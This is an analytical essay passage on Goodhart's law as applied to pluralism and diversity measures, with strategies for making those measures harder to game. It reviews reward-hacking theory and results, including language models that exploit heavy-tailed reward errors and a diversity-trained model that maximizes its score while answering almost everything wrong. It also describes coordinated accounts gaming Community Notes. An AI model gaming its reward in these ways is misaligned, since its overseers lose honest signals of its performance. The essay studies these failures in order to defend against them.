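
### Can a measure never mislead?

Reinforcement learning has an exact version of the demand that a measure never mislead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function gives points for each action in each situation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a true reward function and a proxy for it hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

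The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one, though it sometimes rates them equally. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

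Proxies like the one that counts two rooms are no longer safe when policies can involve chance and the optimizer can adjust the probabilities freely. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds when comparing only policies with nearly the highest score.

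The proof depends on linearity. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the points for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. Each reward function is therefore like a flat slope over the space of possible weights. If two slopes face different ways, there is always a direction that goes up one and down the other.

A diversity index of a model's answers isn't a slope of this kind. Suppose a chatbot can recommend that families take disputes to a court or to the village elders. If each recommendation earns a fixed number of points, a chatbot that gives each half the time earns their average, which never exceeds the higher score. But the order-2 index is 2 for that mixture and 1 for either recommendation alone. No set of points for single answers can reproduce those values, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the index.

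This offers little comfort, because some pluralism measures do score single answers. Overton coverage is one, and its average is a weighted sum, so the theorem applies to it directly. A national index also fits if we treat the whole society as the situation and reward the government each year according to the index. The index would then have to agree with true pluralism even about gambles, such as a coin toss between a very uniform society and a very diverse one.

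The argument about directions also works on curved surfaces, at least over short distances. Wherever two smooth measures rise in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this idea to extend the impossibility result to a problem without the linearity that Skalse and colleagues relied on. The paper studies faulty models of an environment, so it doesn't settle the question for diversity indices.

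For the Hill numbers, though, an example is enough to show that different orders can rank societies differently. The society with communities of 600, 200, 100, 50 and 50 scores higher at order 1 than the one with 400, 400 and 200, but lower at order 2. Even if true pluralism were exactly the order-2 index, a statistics office that used order 1 would sometimes report a loss as a gain. And if true pluralism also depends on something the population shares don't capture, such as whether people can leave, the index can rise slightly while pluralism falls a lot.

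The situation improves when the optimizer has only a short list of options. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without ranking them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in this result by adding the condition that the policies don't differ along only a single line. A ministry choosing between three bills might therefore have a simple index that never misleads it. But the theorem doesn't identify that index, and its guarantee for the three bills doesn't cover a fourth that the optimizer drafts.

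Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable measure may never be hacked. Their result makes it unreasonable to expect a measure that never misleads, but we might still get one that does more good than harm.

### Errors at the top of the scale

In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest scores also selects large errors. How much this matters depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They prove that the distribution of extreme errors determines which occurs.

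*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to the training of language models. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. A model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score, without any gain in true value, by behaving normally almost all the time and occasionally producing an output with a huge score.

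If errors are independent of the true value, huge errors are extremely rare, and the true value has no upper limit, the result reverses, and the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have few extreme scores, which suggests but does not prove that huge errors are extremely rare in those models.

Most pluralism indices have an upper limit. With a fixed list of five communities, no Hill number exceeds 5, and Overton coverage can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that an upper limit on the score prevents the catastrophic case. Counts of communities, newspapers or encyclopedia articles have no natural limit, so they lack this protection. But a limit doesn't prevent ordinary gaming. The embedding distance between answers is also limited, and a model trained only for diversity nearly reached the maximum while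 getting almost every test question wrong.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only cases with ordinary true values have errors. Almost all the very high scores then come from ordinary cases with large errors, so the expected true value stays within about one standard deviation of the average, however high the score. Something similar could happen with an index if auditors examined unusual societies closely but accepted ordinary societies' reports without checking them.

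### When the effect is benign

Optimists get their best formal support from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, who drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. They study the case in which both follow a normal distribution. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be large where the true value is low. Among cases that score above a very high threshold m, the expected true value is approximately

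(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

If the true value and the error are independent and have equal variance, this gives m/2, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, so a is larger than b. The fraction is then positive for any covariance, so the true value keeps rising with the score.

They call this effect benign because the goal keeps improving, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls to zero. If it applied to countries, the highest scorers would all be unusually pluralistic, but we could hardly use the index to tell which was the most pluralistic. Such a measure would work as an objective but fail as an indicator, which is the reverse of what people usually expect from Goodhart's law.

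The result depends on the assumption that real difference varies more than error, and optimization can make that false. Across all the ways the city can spend its full budget of 100 units, each extra point of V lowers C by five points, so the variance of C is 25 times the variance of V, and their covariance is −5 times the variance of V. With V as the true value and C as the error, the fraction is (1 − 5)/(1 + 25 − 10), or −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less real difference. The possible budgets don't follow a normal distribution, but the fraction is exact here because the score equals 100 − 4V.

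The benign result could therefore hold in a survey of countries where nobody is trying to raise the index, because the real differences between those countries may well be larger than the errors in measuring them. Once someone optimizes the index, easy ways of gaming it become common, and the errors begin to vary more than the real differences do. The tests by Lee and colleagues give some evidence of this, since most of the rise in their wording score came from solutions that shared an approach.

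Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. The errors are heavy-tailed, and the largest ones tend to occur where the true value is small. With one choice of numbers, doubling the threshold score cuts the expected true value to about a quarter. In this example, the fall is faster when extreme errors are rarer. This artificial case proves only that such a collapse is possible, but a uniform state that sets up fake parties also combines little real difference with large errors.

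### Doing better than before

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how people choose measures. A designer adopts a number after seeing that it correlates with what matters in ordinary behaviour. The definition therefore requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

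In one of their examples, a higher average traffic speed goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But an optimizer that controlled some of the cars and maximized average speed used them to block the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, and in all of them optimizing the proxy without restraint did worse than the base policy. In their language model experiment, it lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. Adding a well-tuned penalty for departing from the base policy raised the true reward to 16.9 instead.

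They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the frequencies of situations and actions have moved from the base policy. If we express both gains in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the score rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the same rise takes a larger departure, with a χ² of 4, the guaranteed minimum is −0.25, so the true value may still have risen but could also have fallen.

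A guarantee like this could justify modest use of a pluralism measure. Suppose that in ordinary elections a higher effective number of parties goes with more real competition. A reform that raises the number by making it cheaper to register a party keeps politics fairly close to what it was, so the correlation probably still holds. Setting up fake parties would be a large departure if they were rare in the elections that produced the correlation. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that never occur under the base policy, so it doesn't cover new ways of gaming the measure.

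The formula doesn't apply directly to a diversity index, however. Like the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, it concerns rewards for single actions in single situations, so it needs the same reinterpretation, with the whole society as the situation. And nobody can calculate r without an independent way to observe true pluralism.

Even where the guarantee applies, an optimizer that moves further from ordinary behaviour needs a larger rise in the score to be sure of any true gain, and strong optimization usually means moving far. Limiting an optimizer's power is therefore an established proposal, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss it. A pluralism measure thus has a fair chance of doing more good than harm under gentle pressure. Under strong pressure, that depends on real difference remaining the easiest way to raise the score, which these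 theorems don't ensure.

### Failing where people can see it

Some failures are obvious without a theory of pluralism or an index. People would reject a model that writes gibberish, and users noticed Gemini's pictures of German soldiers. In other cases, people see nothing wrong. When the model used fewer mathematical methods, its accuracy and diversity score both rose. When real difference in the city fell from 10 points to 3.3, the city had a slightly better score and many more colourful signs.

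People notice a failure if it damages something they already look at, which has little to do with the formula. Strong optimization can make the remaining failures harder to see. Suppose the city considers 100 plans, of which 80 are honest and 20 score higher than any honest plan by gaming the measure. An auditor catches and removes 18 of the 20. The city then adopts the plan with the highest remaining score, which is one of the two that the auditor missed. Although the audit caught 90% of the gamed plans, the city still ends up with one, and its faults are unusually hard to find.

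Neth notes that the harm from optimizing a proxy may be delayed, and that when things get worse it can be hard to tell whether the optimization was the cause. If parents stop speaking a small language to their children this year, the number of speakers may hardly change for decades. By the time the number falls, officials could blame migration or television, and few people young enough to raise children would still speak the language.

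Other failures are easy to discover by asking the right people. The index gives no sign of trouble in the region with 500 cultures, but the young man who couldn't find work in the city could tell an inspector that he wanted to leave.

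## Ways of using a pluralism measure that are harder to game

The designer of a pluralism measure can't stop an optimizer from looking for the easiest way to raise the score, but can often change which way is easiest. The city with a budget of 100 units has a score that adds the square roots of real and cosmetic difference. A real point takes 5 units and a cosmetic point takes 1, so the city ends up with 3.3 points of real difference. If a cosmetic point also took 5 units, the same optimizer would produce 10. Making real difference easier to produce also works. If a real point took 2.5 units and a cosmetic point still took 1, the city would end up with 11.4 points of real difference.

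Most proposed remedies try to make pluralism harder to fake. Others limit how strongly the optimizer pursues the measure, or stop rewarding it for raising the number. None blocks every attack, and several have drawbacks even when everyone is honest.

### Discounting copies

One defence against manufactured groups is to give less weight to clones, which are exact or near copies of a type already counted. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply this idea to training chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and software uses their choices to fit a reward function that scores each answer. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, so adding copies can change the ranking.

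Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about art, one about romance and one about food. Art beats romance 60% of the time and food 60% of the time, and romance beats food 85% of the time. Romance wins 62.5% of its comparisons and art wins 60%, so romance ranks first. Then someone adds a near-copy of the romance description. The original wins only half of its comparisons with the copy, so its average falls to 58.3%. Art still averages 60% and now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

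Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A copy then takes most of its weight from the original. They prove that adding a close enough copy barely changes the scores under this method, and that the standard method lacks this protection. In a small test, they had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play annotators with different tastes. Adding near-copies moved the highest score from romance to art under the standard method but hardly changed the scores under the weighted one. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

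An answer and its near-copy can get very different weights. In one of the paper's examples, three answers sit at the corners of a square, and one of them has 37.5% of the weight. When a near-copy is added a short way along one side from that corner, the original keeps 2.5% and the copy gets 39.5%. This is harmless in training, because people like the two answers about equally. But if the weights were council seats, someone could take nearly all of a community's seats by founding a slightly more moderate copy of it.

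The guarantee also covers only copies that the software identifies as close. Answers without near neighbours get the largest weights, so an optimizer would try to make its copies look unlike everything else, and odd wording might be enough. Discounting similarity can also hurt a community that really lies between two others, as in the example of communities A, B and C.

### Rewarding agreement between unlike groups

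Another way to discount coordinated support is to reward whatever unlike groups both favour. Researchers have tried this most extensively with quadratic funding, which divides a pot of money between projects according to people's donations. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project receives $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. That person could therefore increase the project's funding a hundredfold by posing as 100 donors. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which introduced the method, names collusion and fraud as the method's main vulnerabilities.

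*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a modified rule that calculates subsidies from the groups donors belong to. For each pair of groups, the rule adds up the donations from people in the first group but not the second, does the same for people in the second but not the first, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. A project gets a subsidy only if people on both sides of at least one pair donate to it. The table shows the subsidy for 100 donors who give $1 each, before the platform scales all subsidies to fit its budget.

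| Number of separate, equal groups | Quadratic funding | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,900 | $0 |
| 2 | $9,900 | $100 |
| 10 | $9,900 | $900 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $9,900 |

The last row shows that if 100 colluding donors can pass as 100 separate groups, the modified rule gives them as much as the original would have. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, stopped grouping donors by the exact set of projects they supported because colluders could end up in separate groups by giving small sums to different projects.

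Gitcoin settled on treating each project's donors as a group. Since late 2023, 32 of its 38 funding rounds have used this modified rule or a blend of it and quadratic funding, and these rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight volunteer managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought the modified rule distributed money better than quadratic funding. But one pointed out that it penalizes people who independently reach the same conclusion about which projects are good, because they look like a clique. Half of the managers worried that it gave people less reason to take part. The rule's designers ran this study, and one of them had worked part-time at Gitcoin.

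Rules with stronger protection against collusion have been hard to use. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) reports that two earlier rules failed its definition of collusion resistance, and that a third sometimes took a donation without increasing the project's funding. Gitcoin's first version of the modified rule mathematically guaranteed a limit on what a coordinated group could extract. But donors' groups overlapped so much that the rule discounted nearly every donation, and projects received almost equal amounts. The designers gave up the guarantee so that funding would again differ between projects.

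The social network X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) shows that coordinated accounts can imitate people with opposing views and then pretend to agree. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-average scores, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold for publication with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. This result applies to the core formula without X's other defences. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, say X has since added protection against the attack.

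Requiring agreement can keep helpful notes from being published even without fake accounts. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. With honest raters and about as few ratings per note as on X, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition they tried. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, so much of the loss probably comes from having too few ratings. Opponents can also block notes deliberately. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

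Letting either side veto a decision is tolerable for corrections to misleading posts, which should persuade people on both sides, but it would be a poor way to protect communities. Agreement between unlike groups is good evidence of broad support, but many ways of life matter only to the people who live them. If a city funded only the schools that unlike groups supported, a small community's school would get nothing unless outsiders wanted it too.

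### Counting only views that people hold

A chatbot that earns points for each viewpoint it mentions can make some up, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* pairs coverage with validity. It calculates validity as the share of the answer's views that people actually support. In the earlier example, the model lists ten views and matches five of the ten reference viewpoints, so coverage and validity are both 0.5. The ten extra guesses, three of which match, raise coverage to 0.8 but lower validity to 0.4.

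Whether guessing raises the score depends on how the designer combines the two numbers. If the designer multiplies them, the guesses raise the score from 0.25 to 0.32, but if the designer uses the lower of the two, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Multiplication still penalizes guesses that match nothing, since ten of them would cut the product to 0.125. Using the lower number is stricter, but it could also lead a model to leave out a rare view because it is uncertain whether anyone holds that view.

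The list of views that people hold may be incomplete, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends recording who proposed and who validated each view, and looking for views that models rarely mention. Small communities are easy to miss. In a country of a million people, a random survey of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including even one member of a community of 50.

An optimizer can also make an invented view valid by getting people to hold it. A system that talks with millions of users needs to persuade only a few of them, or a company could pay some people to say they agree. Requiring more supporters makes this harder but excludes more real minorities. The rule also gives no credit for new ideas. A good new proposal for settling debts has no supporters at first, so a chatbot would lose points for suggesting it.

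### Matching a population's views

If a score measures how closely a model's answers match the views of a population, adding variety beyond what people already have does not raise the score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using several reward functions instead of one, with weights that add up to 1. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the functions that prefer A should have a combined weight of 0.7. Halpern and colleagues call this pairwise calibration.

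If 70% of people prefer an answer, a single function that always sides with the majority treats that as 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, three with human ratings and one with ratings by software. On prompts kept out of training, two to four models together had a smaller error than the best possible single function. They also prove that the number of functions needed for a given average squared error is at most proportional to one divided by that error, whatever the size of the population. This makes matching practical, though they didn't test what happens when someone optimizes hard against the match.

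Matching every comparison doesn't guarantee that the functions represent anybody. Suppose half of a country wants courts to settle disputes and the eldest child to inherit, and the other half wants village elders and equal inheritance. One function could rank courts and equal inheritance highest, while another ranks elders and inheritance by the eldest child highest. With equal weights, the two functions match the country's even split on both questions, but nobody holds either combination of views. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that very different populations can produce the same pairwise shares, so this kind of data can't reveal the mistake.

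A small overall error can also hide the loss of a whole viewpoint. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the total, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. Reporting omitted answers separately from the overall match helps reveal this loss.

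Matching would remove the incentive to spread the old hatred in the valley, because a chatbot gains nothing by recruiting more people to a view that 4% hold. But it would also make the chatbot express that hatred in 4% of its answers. Halpern and colleagues say matching may be the wrong aim for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

The remaining way to game the measure is to change the population. A company could survey only its most typical users, make the service unpleasant for people whose views are hard to match, or gradually persuade everyone to accept the answers its model already gives. Using an old survey would prevent the last of these, but then the chatbot would hold back changes in opinion. If 30% of people preferred village elders in 2026 and only 10% do in 2036, a chatbot that still matches the 2026 survey recommends elders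 three times as often as people would. Frequent surveys keep up with such changes, but they also record any changes the chatbot caused.

### Setting a floor

A government could require that a pluralism index stay above some floor and have its officials optimize something else, such as health. The officials would then gain nothing by raising the index further above the floor. In the region with 500 cultures, a fifth of the people in each of the other 499 cultures could move to a popular one without breaching a floor of 20, since the index would fall only to about 24.

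The floor works less well when the index is close to it. Suppose the city now has 10 points each of real and cosmetic difference, which cost 60 units and give a score of 6.3. The council makes this score the floor and asks an optimizer to meet it as cheaply as possible. The optimizer cuts real difference by almost 90%, to 1.1 points, raises cosmetic difference to 27.8 points, and gets the same score for 33.3 units. If a cosmetic point cost as much as a real one, the optimizer would keep 10 points of each, so a floor is much safer when combined with a remedy that makes faking expensive.

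Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes suggests that if pluralism competes with health for money and the officials' score counts only health, they will let pluralism fall to the lowest level allowed. That floor then becomes the level people get, so the government should choose one that would be acceptable permanently. Near the floor, officials would again have a reason to trap people in small communities. It would be safer to have a fall to the floor trigger an independent inquiry, and to forbid officials to restore the index by making communities harder to leave.

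### Limiting the pressure

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that optimizes less than it could. It starts with a set of ordinary plans, such as those a city's officials would normally propose, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, rather than always taking the highest-scoring plan.

Taylor proved that if a quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of plans, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of picking an ordinary plan at random. Suppose that out of 1,000 ordinary plans, one games the index and gets the highest score. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% chooses that plan 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer always chooses it. This limit holds even if nobody can recognize the gamed plan, which is a considerable advantage over an audit.

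But the protection disappears if gaming is common. In the earlier example with 100 plans, 20 were gamed and scored higher than any honest plan, so the top 10% are all gamed. Picking at random from the top half reduces the chance of a gamed plan to 40%, which is still twice the 20% chance when picking at random from all 100.

The way to attack a quantilizer is therefore to make gamed plans common. Officials notice which proposals the city adopts and submit more like them, and a language model that drafts plans from past examples will copy whatever tricks they contain. Even if each decision has only a 1% chance of selecting a gamed plan, a city that makes 500 decisions should expect to adopt about five. The quantilizer also gives up some good results, because it is as unlikely to choose the one outstanding honest plan in 1,000 as it is to choose an equally rare gamed one.

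### Checking against other measures

A held-out measure can reveal gaming, as GPT-5.2's separate count did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. But it can also share the original measure's weakness, as the discriminator did in the tests of MoDA.

*Putting Psychology to the Test* recommends testing models on continually revised batteries of tasks as a partial protection against Goodhart's law. The measures in a battery need to make different errors, as the city's budget shows. When the score is a simple sum, the city spends only on real difference if each cosmetic point earns less than a fifth of a point. Suppose the city uses three checks that each miss half of the cosmetic variation, and gives credit only to what passes all three. If the checks' errors are independent, an eighth of the cosmetic variation passes, so each cosmetic point earns 0.125 points on average and the city gets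 20 points of real difference. If all three miss the same half, each cosmetic point earns 0.5 points on average and the city gets no real difference.

Three embedding models trained on similar text will probably miss many of the same things. A survey of members, an audit of a community's finances and a record of who marries whom are more likely to fail in different ways. For language models, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* distinguishes between testing on held-out questions, held-out groups of people and held-out later periods. A model that does well on new questions may still misrepresent a group that was missing from its training data.

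A held-out measure loses its independence if decisions depend on it. A developer who releases whichever version of a model has the best held-out score also selects for that measure's errors, even though no version was trained on it. Replacing the measure every year makes it harder to learn how to exploit it, but Goodhart's law applies to each new measure too.

Replacing the measure often also makes a slow decline hard to see, because this year's number can't be compared with the number from ten years ago. A statistics office could keep one old measure running with no rewards attached. Governments would have to resist tying rewards to it, though, and its long, trusted record would make them want to.

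### Protecting exit, dissent and new institutions

A government can also protect the ways people keep, change and create cultures, without trying to control how many cultures there are. People need to be able to leave a community, disagree with it openly and found new schools, churches or newspapers. Such protection lowers the price of real difference, like the fall from 5 units to 2.5 in the city's budget, without paying anyone to produce it. The government also has to accept the result, even if many cultures lose their members.

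Statistics on departures, published criticism and new associations are easy to game if officials are rewarded for them. An official can increase departures by making life in small communities unpleasant, increase criticism by paying tame critics, and increase the number of associations by having friends register empty ones. The statistics are also ambiguous, since a community that nobody leaves may be happy or hard to leave.

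Evaluators could learn more by following people who want to do something specific, such as leave their community, found a school or publish a complaint. Suppose a survey privately asks residents whether they want to leave their community, and 200 say yes. A year later, 90 have left, 60 have changed their minds, and 50 have tried and failed. Evaluators should find out why those 50 failed, whatever the index score is. Inspectors could also pose as ordinary applicants for a school licence to see how long it takes to get one.

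An official who recognizes the inspectors can approve their applications quickly and keep everyone else waiting. Frightened people may not admit that they want to leave, and schools can raise children who never consider leaving. Leaving achieves little if every community has the same administrator. In the region with 500 cultures, a woman who moves from one to another still depends on the same job exchange, housing office and schools. People therefore also need alternatives that the system doesn't run.

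Legal rights have an advantage over any of these statistics. If the young man who couldn't find work in the city can sue the job exchange, he doesn't have to wait until enough people like him appear in an index. A government can weaken this protection by appointing friendly judges or making lawsuits slow, but it then has to deal with people who know what happened to them and want a remedy.

### Can diversity protect its own measure?

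*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents mitigates proxy failure, another name for the Goodhart effect. It is a commentary on an article that treats proxy failure as an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals. The title overstates the argument, which is that diversity mitigates the problem, not that it solves it.

Suppose ten cities judge their schools by ten different measures. An error in one city's measure affects only that city's schools. Parents there can compare the results with those of the other nine cities, and some will move or demand a change. If a national government ranks all the cities by one measure, the same error affects schools in every city, and parents have no city without the error to compare with.

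A country that already has independent newspapers, universities and churches can use them to discover that its pluralism index is wrong, and a good index can show when they begin to disappear. The argument is therefore not circular, even though it relies on diversity to protect a measure that is supposed to protect diversity. But this protection weakens as independent institutions disappear, so the fewest people are left to find the index's mistakes when the country most needs it to be accurate.

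Diversity among the measures can also be fake. Ten statistics offices that depend on one ministry may publish ten different indices and all avoid the same subject. Similarly, cities that buy the same AI system may make the same mistakes even if they choose different measures. If the government uses another index to check the offices' independence, officials can game that index too. People outside the government need to be able to set up their own office, get the data and publish a different answer. This is a good reason to protect independent institutions while they are still strong, but not to add their number to an optimizer's score.

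The table lists the remedies with the failures they address and the attacks they leave open.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Attack left open |
|---|---|---|
| Discount copies | Split groups and paraphrases | Make copies look unlike one another |
| Reward agreement between unlike groups | Coordinated support from one group | Imitate opposing groups, or withhold support as a veto |
| Count only views that people hold | Invented viewpoints | Persuade or pay a few people to hold them |
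| Match a population's views | Rewards for ever more variety | Change people's views, or choose whom to survey |
| Set a floor | Pressure to keep raising the index | Meet the floor with cosmetic variation, or trap people near it |
| Pick at random from the better ordinary plans | Rare and extreme ways of gaming | Make gamed plans ordinary |
| Use held-out and changing measures | Exploiting one measure's errors | Exploit errors that the measures share |
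| Protect exit, dissent and new institutions | Differences kept up at people's expense | Stage the statistics, or shape what people want |
| Rely on a changing pool of independent institutions | One measure's errors spreading everywhere | Make dependent institutions look independent |
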